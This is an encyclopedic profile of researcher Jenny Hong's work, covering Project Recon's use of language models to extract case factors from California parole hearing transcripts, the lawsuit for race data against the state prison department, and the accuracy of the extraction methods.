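# Jenny Hong: research on parole hearings, legal text and language models

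## Who is Jenny Hong, and what has Hong worked on?

Jenny Hong is a computer scientist who earned a doctorate at Stanford University in March 2023 with a study of parole in California. Parole is conditional release from prison, and for people serving life sentences in the state, it depends on a hearing. Afterwards, the public can see only a written transcript, which averages 150 pages. Earlier researchers read these transcripts by hand, at most 754 in one study. Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, used natural language processing (NLP), in which computer programs analyse or produce human language, to study 35,105 transcripts, or about five million pages.

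The dissertation grew out of a larger research project of the same name, which Hong led with Catalin Voss. The project's members argued that machine learning in criminal law should help people review past decisions instead of predicting how someone will behave. They had to sue the state's prison department for part of their data.

### Education and early work

Hong earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, with Stephen Boyd as adviser. Boyd's field is convex optimization, which means finding the best value of a quantity, subject to constraints, in problems whose shape (roughly, a bowl with a single bottom) lets a computer solve them fast. Hong's main work from this period is Convex.jl, a free software package for solving such problems in Julia, a programming language for technical computing.

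Users of Convex.jl type a problem in notation close to ordinary mathematical notation. Udell, Hong and colleagues explained in *Convex Optimization in Julia* (2014) that the package breaks the problem into a tree of simple functions with known properties, applies a fixed set of rules to check that the whole is convex, rewrites it in a standard form and passes it to a suitable solver. The rules never accept a non-convex problem, but they also fail to recognise some convex ones. One of the paper's examples is to find three numbers whose largest absolute value is as small as possible, where the first two must add up to 5 and the third may not exceed the second. It takes three lines of code to state (the answer is 2.5). Hong counts the package among the most starred Julia projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

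Hong applied to doctoral programmes only because Boyd suggested it. In the dissertation's acknowledgments, Hong recalls that Boyd thought a PhD might be compatible with an interest in social justice.

### The doctorate and Project Recon

Hong joined Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering as a PhD student in 2017, according to a short Stanford Data Science profile, *Jenny Hong*. Johan Ugander was Hong's primary adviser, and Christopher Manning, an NLP researcher, was the co-adviser. Itai Ashlagi and Sharad Goel were the other committee members. Stanford's library record for the dissertation lists the author as Yun Hong, the name also used in the dissertation's copyright notice, but gives Jenny Hong in the statement of responsibility.

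Hong credits Nick McKeown and Kristen Bell with inspiring Project Recon, and thanks advisers Ugander and Manning for taking in what had been "an academic foster child". In 2019, while the project was under way, Bell published a separate analysis of 426 parole hearings of people who were young at the time of their crimes, so the team had a member with first-hand knowledge of parole transcripts. Voss was Hong's closest collaborator. By Hong's account, the two had equal shares in the project and ran it together from 2017 to 2023. Bell now leads it.

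Ten paid research assistants read and coded transcripts by hand. Graham Todd was first author of a 2020 paper on finding unusual passages in hearings. Derek Chong worked with Hong and Manning on two papers, one about extracting facts from the transcripts and one about finding mistakes in hand-labelled data. Bell, Hong, McKeown and Voss set out the project's general argument in a 2021 law journal article. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, represented the team in court.

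Hong had at least two other research projects at Stanford. One, with Natalie Marine-Street and Estelle Freedman, is a study of the history and memory of sexual violence, using more than 4,000 oral history transcripts from over 20 collections. Like the parole hearings, these are long records of people talking, and there are too many for a historian to read closely. Hong directed the computational linguistics research and advised undergraduates who built software for it, including annotation tools that other oral historians now use. The other project, with Christopher Potts, was more technical and was on ways to represent words and networks together as numbers.

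### Meta, and the connection to Daniel Ho

On a personal page that apparently dates from 2023, Hong lists the next job as research scientist on Meta's Responsible AI team. Some of the team's members lost their jobs earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. In November, Meta announced that it was breaking up the team and moving most of the remaining members to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023).

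It is not publicly known whether Hong moved with one of those groups or left the company. The author page for Jenny Hong in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, lists no paper after 2022, and the latest work found elsewhere is a 2023 working paper with Bell and others. The Meta job is best taken as Hong's position in 2023, since the current one is unknown.

Another Stanford group, the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), also brings machine learning to public decision-making. Its director is the law professor Daniel Ho (Stanford Law School, *Daniel E. Ho*). The only documented link between Hong and RegLab is that Hong and Ho both co-wrote a 2021 report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The link is weak because the report has more than a hundred authors. Ho did not sit on Hong's dissertation committee, and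 Hong is not among the named contributors to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how federal agencies use AI and the project of Ho's closest to Hong's research. No known public RegLab page lists Hong as a member, but the lab's description of itself names no members.

### How a California parole hearing works

California has more people serving life sentences than the next three states, Texas, Florida and Georgia, combined. When Hong was writing, people serving life with the possibility of parole made up about 30 per cent of the state's roughly 131,000 prisoners. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (CDCR) runs the prisons, and its Board of Parole Hearings decides who is suitable for release. The Board schedules a person's first hearing about a year before they complete their minimum term.

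The hearing takes place in the prison. A commissioner, whom the Governor appoints to the Board for a three-year term, presides with the help of a deputy commissioner. The parole candidate sits across from them with a lawyer. If the candidate cannot afford one, the Board picks and pays the lawyer, whereas in a criminal trial the court does. A district attorney from the county of conviction may attend in person or by video. Victims and their next of kin have a right to attend and speak. The candidate's family and friends have no right to attend and may not take part, and journalists need the Board's permission to watch.

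The commissioner and deputy spend most of the hearing asking about the candidate's life before the conviction, the crime, conduct and activities in prison, and plans for life outside. They have the prison file, with its records of misconduct, classes and work, along with letters for and against release. They also have a risk assessment by a forensic psychologist employed by the Board who has interviewed the candidate. In some cases they consult a confidential part of the file that nobody else at the hearing may see. Hong uses the term "case factors" for facts of this sort that may affect the outcome, such as a job offer, a disciplinary record or a level of education.

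After the questions, the district attorney and the candidate's lawyer may ask for clarifications and make closing statements. The candidate speaks next, followed by the victim or next of kin. Then the commissioner and deputy deliberate and announce a decision with their reasons.

Under state law, the Board "shall normally" grant parole once the candidate has served the minimum term, unless release would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. In practice, the Board usually denies parole. It scheduled 6,061 hearings in 2019 and granted parole in 1,184 cases, or 19.5 per cent. Candidates waive or postpone many scheduled hearings, so the rate among hearings that went ahead was probably higher. When the Board denies parole, it also decides how long the candidate must wait for the next hearing. The default is fifteen years, and the Board may shorten it to ten, seven, five or three only on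 clear and convincing evidence that public safety does not require a longer wait.

The legal test may be part of the reason for so much variation. Regulations direct the Board to weigh fifteen factors, several of which are vague. One counts against a candidate whose crime showed an "exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". Two commissioners could apply that phrase to the same file in good faith and disagree, and the law gives them wide discretion.

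The Board has an internal unit that checks parole decisions, and the Governor can reverse them in murder cases. But staff in the Governor's office told the researchers that they review every grant of parole and only a small fraction of denials. Governor Gray Davis reversed 97 per cent of the Board's grants, while Governor Jerry Brown reversed 14 per cent in 2015. A candidate who loses can go to court but has no right to an appointed lawyer. The court will rule for the candidate only if the record lacks even a "modicum" of evidence of current dangerousness, so in practice nearly everyone who loses has to wait for the next hearing.

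The rules also changed during the years Hong studied, which makes early and late hearings harder to compare. In 2008 voters passed Marsy's Law, which lengthened the wait for another hearing after a denial and extended victims' rights. That year the California Supreme Court also ruled that the gravity of the crime can justify keeping someone in prison only if something else in the record connects it to a current danger. From 2014 the state gave special hearings to people who had committed their crimes before age 18, a limit legislators later raised to 26. A programme for elderly prisoners also started in 2014.

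California's parole hearings are not typical of the country. They generally last over an hour, while boards in some other states spend between 3 and 20 minutes on a case. Some states decide on paperwork alone, and some forbid candidates to bring a lawyer even at their own expense. California's hearings are also mostly for people with life sentences, so their crimes are more serious than those many other boards consider, and people who are repeatedly denied parole more often die in prison. Findings about California may not apply to other states, but its hearings leave much more text to study.

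### From transcripts to data

A court reporter transcribes everything said at the hearing, including the stated reasons for the decision. There is no audio or video recording. The candidate and the public have a right to the transcript, but the Board does not publish the facts of each case in a table. A researcher who wants to know whether similar candidates get similar results therefore has to extract those facts from the dialogue.

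NLP researchers call this task information extraction, which means turning free text into structured facts. A trained reader on Hong's team needed about forty minutes to answer just over 100 questions about one transcript. At that pace, one person would need about 23,000 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work, to get through all 35,105. A program can do the rest if it learns well enough from a small set of transcripts that people have already coded. But some questions are harder than they look. To give the date of a candidate's last disciplinary write-up, a program has to determine whether there were any write-ups, match each one to its date, and pick the latest.

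Hong's main tool was the pre-trained language model, which learns from a large body of general text before researchers adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller set of examples. BERT and GPT-3 were familiar examples at the time, and Bommasani and colleagues included them in a wider class they named foundation models. Pre-trained models are attractive for parole research because expert readers are expensive and coded transcripts are scarce.

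The length of parole hearings made them difficult for these models to process. Most of the models use a design known as the transformer, in which computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a document twice as long takes four times as much. Most transformers of that period could reasonably handle between 500 and 1,000 words at once, while the average hearing is 20,000 words long.

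## How should machine learning be used in criminal law, according to Project Recon?

Most machine learning in American criminal law is used to make predictions about people. Predictive policing programs flag individuals or neighbourhoods as likely sources of crime. Risk assessment tools use facts that fit in a table, such as a person's age, past arrests, job history and marital status, to score how likely that person is to commit violence. The method began with statistical models in the 1920s, and by the time Hong was writing, practitioners across the United States used more than sixty such tools. Judges consider the scores when deciding whom to hold before trial and what sentence to impose, and parole boards consider them when deciding whom to release.

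In *The Recon Approach*, Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) proposed using machine learning to examine the people who make decisions in criminal law. Hong later reworked the article as a dissertation chapter.

Bell and colleagues' objection to risk scores would apply even to a perfect score, because it would serve only the aim of preventing crime and would not show the public how judges and boards behave. Hong adds a comparison with universities, which award degrees for the work a student has done, not for a forecast of whether the student will find a job. Bell and colleagues leave open the usual dispute, in which critics complain that risk scores are inaccurate, racially biased or secret, and defenders reply that human judges are no better on any of these counts. On the critics' side, for example, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a widely used tool predicted no better than people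 with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

In *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), Barabas and colleagues had already argued against prediction. They wanted researchers to use machine learning to find out what drives people to crime, so that the state could lower the risk instead of scoring it. Those researchers would still be studying defendants and prisoners, whereas Project Recon studies parole commissioners.

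### The case for human discretion

Bell and colleagues rely on a distinction between two ideas of justice. Under codified justice, officials apply the same stated rules to every case, using the kinds of facts the rules specify in advance. Under equitable justice, a decision-maker applies moral principles to the particular facts of a case and explains the reasoning. Hong again gives an example from education. A school can graduate everyone who passes the required courses with a minimum grade, but no list of rules could determine when a doctoral student has done enough, so a committee judges each student.

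Codified justice is cheaper, more consistent and less open to prejudice. Equitable justice can take account of unusual circumstances, but that freedom also lets decision-makers be arbitrary or biased. Machine learning suits codified justice well because a trained model is in effect a set of rules that a computer applies the same way every time. The team wanted to see whether machine learning could also improve equitable justice.

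They give three reasons for keeping human discretion. One is that dignity requires letting a person facing punishment explain themselves to another human being, even if a statistical model would reach the same result. They quote a man whose probation terms came from an algorithm: "I can't explain my situation to a computer". This is probably their strongest reason, because it does not depend on people making better decisions than machines. But they acknowledge that the legal scholar Aziz Huq has criticised the view that law morally requires human judgment.

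Another reason is that criminal law has several aims, including proportionate punishment, mercy and room for people to change, and a risk score measures only one of them. This argument is stronger for sentencing than for parole in California. The legal test for parole there is about danger, which a risk score comes fairly close to measuring.

Finally, Bell and colleagues argue that people who want to replace human judgment assume it will stay the same while algorithms improve. Tools that expose mistakes could help people improve too, though the researchers admit that nobody yet knows by how much.

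### Reconnaissance and reconsideration

The Recon approach has two parts, and both start only after a person has made a decision. The intended users are those who check on judges and commissioners, such as legislators, oversight bodies, lawyers, journalists and researchers.

Reconnaissance describes how a whole body of decisions came out. Researchers first ask people who know the hearings which case factors might matter. A program then extracts about fifty facts from every transcript into a spreadsheet with one row per hearing. Researchers add facts missing from the transcript, such as the candidate's race. They then fit a statistical model to see how strongly each factor is associated with a grant or a denial. A user could ask how Black candidates fare compared with other candidates who have the same crime, time served, age, education and disciplinary record.

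Reconsideration uses the same spreadsheet to find individual cases that break the pattern. Suppose commissioners grant parole in 90 per cent of cases where the candidate has served over 25 years, finished more than 15 programmes and had no write-up for five years. The program lists the other 10 per cent, and the Board's internal review unit, the Governor's staff or a lawyer looking for denials to challenge could then reread those cases. A denial does not become final for 120 days, which leaves time for this review. The reviewer may find a good reason for the denial that isn't in the spreadsheet, in which case the decision stands. The reviewers' conclusions go back into the program so that it can learn which kinds of flagged case people tend to reverse.

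This work is modelled on a study of the death penalty by David Baldus and others, who collected facts by hand from thousands of case records. They found that a death sentence was more likely when the victim was white than when the victim was Black. Their study led to decades of litigation and to new state laws, but it also showed the limits of statistics in court. In 1987 the US Supreme Court recognised the disparity but held that it did not prove a constitutional violation.

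Bell and colleagues think the approach could extend to sentencing, bail and immigration hearings. It requires decisions that involve judgment, records that contain most of what mattered, and enough time to undo a mistake. A police officer's decision to use force does not meet the last two conditions. California parole does not fully meet the records condition either, because commissioners sometimes consult a confidential file. The reason for a denial that looks strange in the transcript may be in that file.

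A simpler plan would be for commissioners to fill in a form after each hearing. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho suggested something similar for government agencies in 2020. (Ho gave the Recon team early advice, according to the article's acknowledgments.) Bell and colleagues would welcome a form, but it would not cover past hearings, and nobody can list in advance every factor that will turn out to matter.

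Commissioners might also fill it in badly. The team's software found a hearing at which a commissioner called the candidate a "smart ass", and few commissioners would report that about themselves. In another case, a commissioner who denied parole said that the candidate disputed part of the crime. At the next hearing the candidate gave the same account, but a different commissioner granted parole and said that the candidate did not dispute it.

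### One candidate and two decision trees

Bell and colleagues used the data from Bell's earlier study of 426 hearings, held in 2014 and 2015, to show how a model might describe commissioners' decisions. One of their models is a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step, an algorithm picks the question that best separates grants from denials.

Suppose the psychologist rated a candidate a medium risk and the candidate's last write-up was seven years ago. The tree first checks whether the psychologist's rating was low risk. It was not, so the tree next checks how long ago the last write-up was. Because it was more than six years ago, the candidate is grouped with 87 past hearings, of which 60 ended in denial and 27 in a grant.

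Commissioners granted parole in 31 per cent of that group's hearings, so neither a grant nor a denial would stand out as a denial does in the 90 per cent example. The tree would need more questions to find a group with more uniform results. With only 426 hearings, the groups soon become too small to be reliable, which is one reason to use all 35,105 hearings.

A slightly different algorithm produced another tree from the same hearings, which first splits candidates by whether they had a write-up in the past five years. The same candidate now starts in a group with everyone whose recent record is clean, including people with low risk ratings, though later splits may separate them again. The two trees predict results about equally well but suggest that different factors matter most to commissioners. A case could therefore look unusual within its group in one tree but not in the other.

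Bell and colleagues say that machine learning researchers had almost no methods for choosing between such trees, because anyone who only wants predictions can use either. This is a serious problem for reconsideration, since the list of flagged cases depends on which cases the model treats as alike. The best single question in the first tree was about a risk rating, which is also awkward for the team's argument, because it means forecasts of behaviour were already closely tied to parole decisions without machine learning.

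Their other prototype finds the past cases most similar to a given one, called its "nearest neighbours". A user describes an imaginary candidate, such as someone who has served 14 years for second-degree murder. The program then plots real cases around that person, with the most similar ones closest. Grants are green, denials are red, and a larger red circle means a longer wait for the next hearing. Someone still has to define similarity, for example by deciding whether a five-year difference in time served matters more than a difference in crime.

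Regression, the standard statistical method for this kind of question, estimates the weight of every factor at once. Bell and colleagues doubted that it suits decisions people make in steps, but Hong's main findings about parole eventually came from regressions.

### What if the past decisions were biased?

A program that learns from past decisions will treat a biased pattern as normal. If commissioners deny parole to Black candidates more often than to similar candidates of other races, the denial of a Black candidate fits the pattern, and the program is less likely to flag it. Reviewers then see fewer such cases and reverse fewer of them, and the program learns from this feedback to flag other kinds of cases. Leaving race out of the data does not prevent this, because other factors can indicate race.

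The worry applies to legal technology in general. In a 2020 case, the federal judge James Wynn warned that talk of "big data" can hide that predictive policing relies on existing data and may reinforce existing problems. People who heard about Project Recon often suggested that the team drop reconnaissance and build only the flagging tool, but Bell and colleagues refused because of this risk. If reconnaissance first shows that being Black lowers a candidate's chances, the public can press for reform and for a corrected tool. That tool could flag a Black candidate's denial whenever the model would have predicted a grant for a non-Black candidate with the same record. It could also look for unusual cases within each racial group and show reviewers each group's cases in proportion to its share of the prison population.

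The correction is incomplete because the record itself may be biased. If prison staff write up Black prisoners more readily, or psychologists rate them as more dangerous, comparing people "with the same record" will hide part of the unfairness.

Feedback from reviewers can distort the tool even when race plays no part. Factors that affect many cases will crowd out those that matter greatly in a few, and the program cannot account for a factor missing from the spreadsheet. Bell and colleagues therefore want developers to consult a wide range of people, including prisoners and their lawyers, about which factors to use, and to consult them again from time to time. They also want developers to publish the list of factors, along with any they rejected and why.

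As a further check, reviewers would sometimes look at a random sample of cases. If they reverse more of those than of the flagged cases, the tool needs fixing. This check only tests whether the tool finds decisions that reviewers are willing to reverse, so if the reviewers share the commissioners' prejudices, the tool could pass while missing the denials that most deserve a second look.

Hong's dissertation also answers the objection that somebody could use the extracted facts to build the risk scores the team opposes. Hong replies that a program could not have many of these facts beforehand, because some, such as childhood abuse, first come out at the hearing and others are in handwritten prison reports. A score would also have little to predict, since under 3 per cent of released lifers in California commit new crimes, and that figure did not rise as the grant rate went from 3 per cent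 to over 20 per cent. The point about rare reoffending is more durable, because the state could improve its record-keeping.

The other objection is that officials might use the tools to overturn parole grants and keep more people in prison. Hong replies that grants already get much closer review than denials, so new information should mostly help people who were denied parole. That seems likely under current practice, but the design doesn't prevent a governor who wants to reverse more grants from asking for a list of unusual ones.

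Bell and colleagues accept that they cannot control what officials do with the results. A board could use the tools to reverse thousands of denials or only a few, and boast about its advanced technology either way.

### Researcher capture and *Voss v. CDCR*

The agency that makes the decisions also holds nearly all the data about them. Bell and colleagues warn that this can lead to "researcher capture", in which researchers soften their criticism to keep their access to the data. An agency might release only selected data, insist on approving the results before publication, or hint that criticism will end that access.

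An official asked the team to remove a researcher who had published evidence of racial disparity in parole, and recommended the Board's own General Counsel as a replacement. The team refused. It proposes a legal right to the data, a check by university ethics boards for capture, and publication of every refusal by an agency, so that refusing harms the agency's reputation at least slightly.

CDCR gave the team the hearing transcripts in response to a public records request. Hong's introduction to the dissertation attributes their release to a court order, but the next chapter and the court papers show that the dispute was about race and ethnicity data. In September 2018, the team asked for the race and ethnicity of people who had sought parole since 2002. CDCR had given Bell such data for the earlier study, and Bell expected the new request to take about two months.

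CDCR instead sent the team through its own research review process, where the project was stuck for nearly a year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The head of the parole board then declined to support the request because a team member had published research criticizing the parole process. When EFF announced the lawsuit, it said one official had offered the records only if Bell left the project. CDCR formally refused to provide the data in March 2019 and again in January 2020, and a final request the next month also failed.

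EFF's lawyers filed the petition on 10 June 2020, a day after learning that an earlier attempt had failed, according to EFF's *Memorandum in Support of Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2020). Some accounts date the lawsuit to May. The lawyers made the failed attempt on 20 May, which is also the date the First Amendment Coalition gives for EFF's press release. The San Francisco Superior Court consolidated the lawsuit with *Brodheim v. CDCR*, a similar case from January that was already before it.

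Under the California Public Records Act, an agency must release a record unless it can prove that an exemption applies. CDCR's *Opposition to Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2020) argued that race was part of a person's criminal offender record. Under state law, an employee who gives such a record to an unauthorised person can face criminal charges. EFF's *Reply in Support of Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2020) answered that race has nothing to do with a criminal record. By CDCR's reasoning, names would also be secret, but CDCR listed parole candidates by name on its website. Its operations manual also allowed staff to disclose a prisoner's race.

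CDCR also relied on one of its regulations, which lists what staff may release about prisoners and does not mention race. EFF replied that an agency cannot exempt itself from the records act by writing its own rule. The same court had ruled against CDCR on these points in a 2016 case that the American Civil Liberties Union brought.

CDCR's best argument was about privacy. The team wanted race data with names attached, and once an agency releases a record under the act, anyone may have it. The people concerned had not been notified or given a chance to object, and some had left prison and were rebuilding their lives. CDCR cited an earlier case in which researchers had asked for the race of California bar applicants but not their names, and said that the parole researchers had not shown why they needed names.

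The team needed identifiers to match each person's race to the right transcript. CDCR could perhaps have done the matching itself and used code numbers, but the researchers would then have depended on the agency they were studying for part of their data. The loss of privacy was also limited. An EFF lawyer told Courthouse News that the information was largely available elsewhere, and some of the public transcripts already stated the candidate's race.

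In favor of disclosure, EFF pointed to Bell's finding that Black candidates had significantly lower chances of parole, and to the history of racial segregation in California's prisons. On 16 July 2020 the court ordered CDCR to release the data, citing "a weighty public interest in disclosure". CDCR did not appeal and handed over the records, almost two years after the team's first request.

The researchers also claimed that CDCR violated the First Amendment by withholding data because of their views. EFF asked the court to put that claim on hold, and CDCR argued that it belonged in an ordinary civil suit. The team won under the records act, so the court apparently never decided whether an agency may withhold data from its critics. Bell and colleagues think they would probably have lost in Georgia, which classifies its parole board's files as "confidential state secrets".

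The team could now combine the transcripts with race and ethnicity data, and with information from CDCR about which candidates had state-appointed lawyers. It could then study whether race, ethnicity or having a state-appointed lawyer was linked to the outcome. CDCR still withholds a small number of transcripts, citing confidentiality.

Bell, who now leads the project, had already seen two California Court of Appeal opinions cite the earlier, hand-coded study. The software has had no comparable use, and no court, parole board or legal group is known to have adopted it. In 2021 the team said the technology for reconsideration was not yet fully developed. In 2023 Hong wrote that the project's partnerships had laid the groundwork for it.

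## How well could language models extract facts from parole hearings?

In 2020, Hong and two colleagues used a language model to point reviewers to odd passages in parole transcripts, with modest success. By the end of 2021, the team could extract some difficult case factors about as reliably as trained readers, but only after people had written rules for where the software should search.

### Why the transcripts are hard to process

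Most hearings were too long for the models of the time to process at once, and the relevant passages were also hard to find. In *Is Natural Language Processing Ready to Take on Legal Hearings?* (2021), an article for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Voss and Hong explained that extraction programs usually find the relevant part of a document by searching for names of people, companies and other known things. This is little help with a parole hearing, where nearly everything is about one person and the facts are scattered through the conversation.

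The team also had few training examples. People had coded only about 3 per cent of the transcripts, which left fewer than 1,200 examples for most factors. Other NLP datasets had at least ten times as many.

*Challenges for Information Extraction from Dialogue in Criminal Law* (Hong, Voss and Manning, 2021) gives an example from about halfway through a hearing. A deputy commissioner goes through a candidate's disciplinary write-ups, which prison staff record on a form called a 115. The list includes attempted murder in 2001, a deadly weapon in 2002, and home-made alcohol and a fight in 2006. After a remark about the course of the candidate's life, the deputy adds, "You picked up a couple of these in 2013." The fact to extract is the year of the latest write-up, 2013. But that sentence does not mention write-ups, so a program has to connect "these" to the forms at the start of the passage.

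Speakers also forget things and correct each other. At another hearing, the candidate remembered that the last write-up was over a work strike but couldn't remember the year. The commissioner had a record of a write-up from about January 2010 involving a mattress, and the candidate had not realised that it counted.

### How the team measured accuracy

The researchers scored their programs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 40 out of 100 candidates have a job offer. A program lists 50 candidates as having one, and 30 of those really do. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the real job offers that it finds, is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

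F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.60 × 0.75) ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

A program could find every job offer by listing all 100 candidates, but its precision would drop to 0.40 and its F1 to 0.57. For factors with several possible answers, such as education level, the team averaged the scores for each answer.

Hong and colleagues estimated that useful research on parole decisions would need an F1 of 0.80 to 0.85 across a broad set of factors. Flagging individual hearings for a second look would probably need a higher score, since a hearing can look unusual just because the program got one of its facts wrong.

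### Finding unusual passages

The first experiment tried to find the strangest parts of hearing transcripts, rather than extract facts, to help reviewers who had no time to read the transcripts in full. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Parole Hearings using Language Models*, Todd, Voss and Hong (2020) applied GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to 30,734 hearings from January 2007 to July 2018.

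Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. High perplexity alone is not much use, because typing errors and broken sentences also cause it. So the team used two copies of GPT-2. They trained one further on 27,577 parole transcripts and left the other as it was. The score for each passage was:

anomaly score = perplexity of the parole model − 0.40 × perplexity of the general model

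The factor of 0.40 puts the two models on the same scale, since their average perplexities were 9.22 and 22.99. Both models predict a typing error badly, so the subtraction largely cancels it out. An insult from a commissioner may be ordinary English but very rare at a parole hearing, so only the parole model predicts it badly and the score is high.

To test this, students marked 179 passages of odd language in 315 transcripts that the researchers had kept out of training. An experienced parole attorney confirmed 68 of them as signs that the hearing had departed from proper procedure. A reviewer who read the 50 highest-scoring chunks of each transcript, out of an average of 105, would have found 68 per cent of the confirmed passages. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for half the text.) Using the parole model alone, the reviewer would have found 57 per cent.

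The method saves little reading, since a reviewer who read a random half of each transcript would find about half of the anomalies. With 20 chunks per transcript, the method found 28 per cent of them, against about 19 per cent by chance. The test also covered only problems that show up as strange language, and a commissioner who misapplies the law in the usual phrases would not stand out.

### Comparing rules with language models

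Hong and colleagues then tried to extract 11 case factors from the full collection of transcripts. They compared five methods, two based on rules and three on pre-trained language models.

For the rule-based methods, the researchers wrote many short, imperfect rules for each factor. One rule for first-degree murder checked whether the words "first degree" appeared in the first ten turns of the conversation. Software then combined the rules' outputs, weighting some more than others. The unsupervised version set the weights without hand-coded answers, while the weakly supervised version used some hand-coded transcripts to set them.

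Two of the language models, DistilBERT and Longformer, had already learned to answer questions by copying words from a text. Longformer could take in 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The third method started from BERT. The team trained it further on all the parole transcripts, then trained a separate copy for each factor. They trained these copies on answers the rules had produced because people had provided so few.

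Of the 55 scores, 48 were below 0.85. The table gives the best score for each factor and the agreement between human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so it is not directly comparable with F1.

| Case factor | Best F1 | Best method | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level test score | 0.94 | BERT | not given |
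| Took part in a gang-related programme | 0.87 | Weakly supervised rules | 0.93 |
| Earliest possible parole date | 0.87 | BERT | 0.61 |
| District attorney opposed parole | 0.83 | BERT and both kinds of rules | 0.99 |
| First-degree murder | 0.80 | BERT | 0.94 |
| Year of arrival in state prison | 0.76 | Longformer | not given |
| Job offer | 0.63 | Weakly supervised rules | 0.77 |
| Psychologist's risk rating | 0.53 | Longformer | 0.80 |
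| Year of last write-up | 0.42 | Longformer | 0.69 |
| Education level | 0.41 | Weakly supervised rules | 0.92 |
| Years served | 0.28 | Unsupervised rules and DistilBERT | not given |

The methods did best on facts with a distinctive form. The test score is a number with one decimal place, and commissioners usually mention it in a short stretch of the hearing. The methods did worst on years served because hearings mention many other periods of time. The question-answering models often picked the wrong one, such as the "15 years" in a sentence of 15 years to life, or two years the candidate had spent in a gang.

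The team's legal collaborators asked how software could detect gang programmes but fail to pick a risk rating from three words, "low", "moderate" and "high". The researchers suspected that the length of the discussion caused the difficulty. Commissioners can talk about risk for several thousand words, and they use the same three words when discussing mental illness or behaviour towards other prisoners. But length cannot explain everything, since the software had to search even longer passages for gang programmes, which probably have more distinctive names.

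Education level was also difficult to extract because the relevant facts could be far apart in a transcript. In one hearing, a commissioner noted that the candidate had a high school diploma. The candidate then talked for about eight thousand words about school sports, becoming a parent, night school and marriage. After that, the commissioner mentioned college classes that the candidate had left out.

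The researchers had expected BERT to do better than the rules that supplied its training answers, but it did not do so consistently, even though it could also learn from the text itself. This suggests that a stronger model was not enough while it still had to find the relevant passage among thousands of words.

### Finding the passage first

*Learning from Limited Labels for Long Legal Dialogue*, a 2021 paper by Hong, Chong and Manning that Hong later included in the dissertation, splits fact extraction into two steps. A program called the Reducer cuts the transcript down to the passages that probably contain the answer. A second program, the Producer, then uses those passages to produce the answer.

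People write the Reducer's rules. Speakers describe someone's schooling in many different ways, but they nearly always use a word such as "GED" (a high school equivalency certificate) or "college". Listing such words is fairly easy, but writing rules to interpret what people say around them is very hard, so the team left the interpretation to a language model. An expert needed about ten hours to write the Reducer rules for one factor, as long as the earlier rule-based method took.

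The paper covered the job offer, risk rating, last write-up and education level, all factors on which the earlier methods had failed. For the job offer, the Reducer first searches for the phrase "job offer" and takes 1,000 characters around each match. It keeps up to two of these segments if they also contain the word "letter", because the team wanted to find written offers, and up to two shorter ones if they do not.

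The Reducer then widens its search, looking for "job" and "offer" within ten words of each other, then for phrases about finding or getting work, then for any word about employment near "letter". As a last resort, it takes up to five segments that mention work at all. It merges overlapping segments, joins the rest and keeps the first 6,500 characters, or roughly 1,200 words. The most precise searches come first, so this limit removes the least promising text.

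In one hearing, the first search would find the right passage because the commissioner asked about job offers, but the Producer would still have to work out whether the candidate had one. The candidate talked about having been a mechanic. When the commissioner asked about an offer as a plumber, the candidate said yes, then said "no" six times, and then mentioned an offer of mechanic's work from a cousin. The commissioner also wrongly thought that the cousin was in the United States. A program that counted the word "no" would get this exchange wrong, and even a person might hesitate over whether a cousin's promise counts as a job offer.

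For the Producer, the team used a version of the language model RoBERTa that could take in 4,096 tokens, and trained it only on the hand-coded answers. A question-answering model normally copies its answer from the text, so for some factors the researchers put a list of possible answers before the passage for the model to choose from.

The scores rose sharply:

| Case factor | Earlier best F1 | New F1 | Human F1 |
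|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Education level | 0.41 | 0.84 | not given |
| Year of last write-up | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Psychologist's risk rating | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The human scores are Hong's estimates of how well one trained reader's answers matched the agreed answer. They come from a different set of transcripts, so they don't show that the software beat people. The new scores are also probably a little high, because the team compared different versions of its models on the same hearings it used for the scores, only 106 for three of the factors and 48 for the last write-up.

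The risk rating is an exception, because a Producer made of simple rules scored 0.83 on it and the language model scored 0.81. Psychologists use several tests that all give results of low, moderate or high, which may have made the overall rating harder for the model to extract. Commissioners tend to introduce that rating with a few stock phrases, which a rule can match.

About 70 per cent of the remaining errors seemed to come from misleading associations between words. In one case, the candidate described both their own education and the victim's, and the model returned the victim's. Another 10 per cent or so came from passages that require background knowledge to understand. A commissioner who asks whether someone is working towards a college degree is assuming that they finished high school, but the model did not make that inference. In the other 20 per cent, the Reducer missed the right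 passage, such as one about a candidate who had been one credit short of graduating from high school.

For the dissertation's final dataset, Hong used language models to extract the job offer, education level and last write-up, and combinations of rules to extract nine other factors. Hong dropped any factor with an F1 score below 0.7, although the team had earlier said such research would need 0.80.

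### Finding mistakes in the hand-coded data

In 15 to 50 per cent of the model's apparent errors, depending on the factor, either the model was right and the hand-coded answer was wrong, or the case was ambiguous. Wrong hand-coded answers can also make training less effective. When the team removed one batch of them, the F1 score for one factor rose by 0.2.

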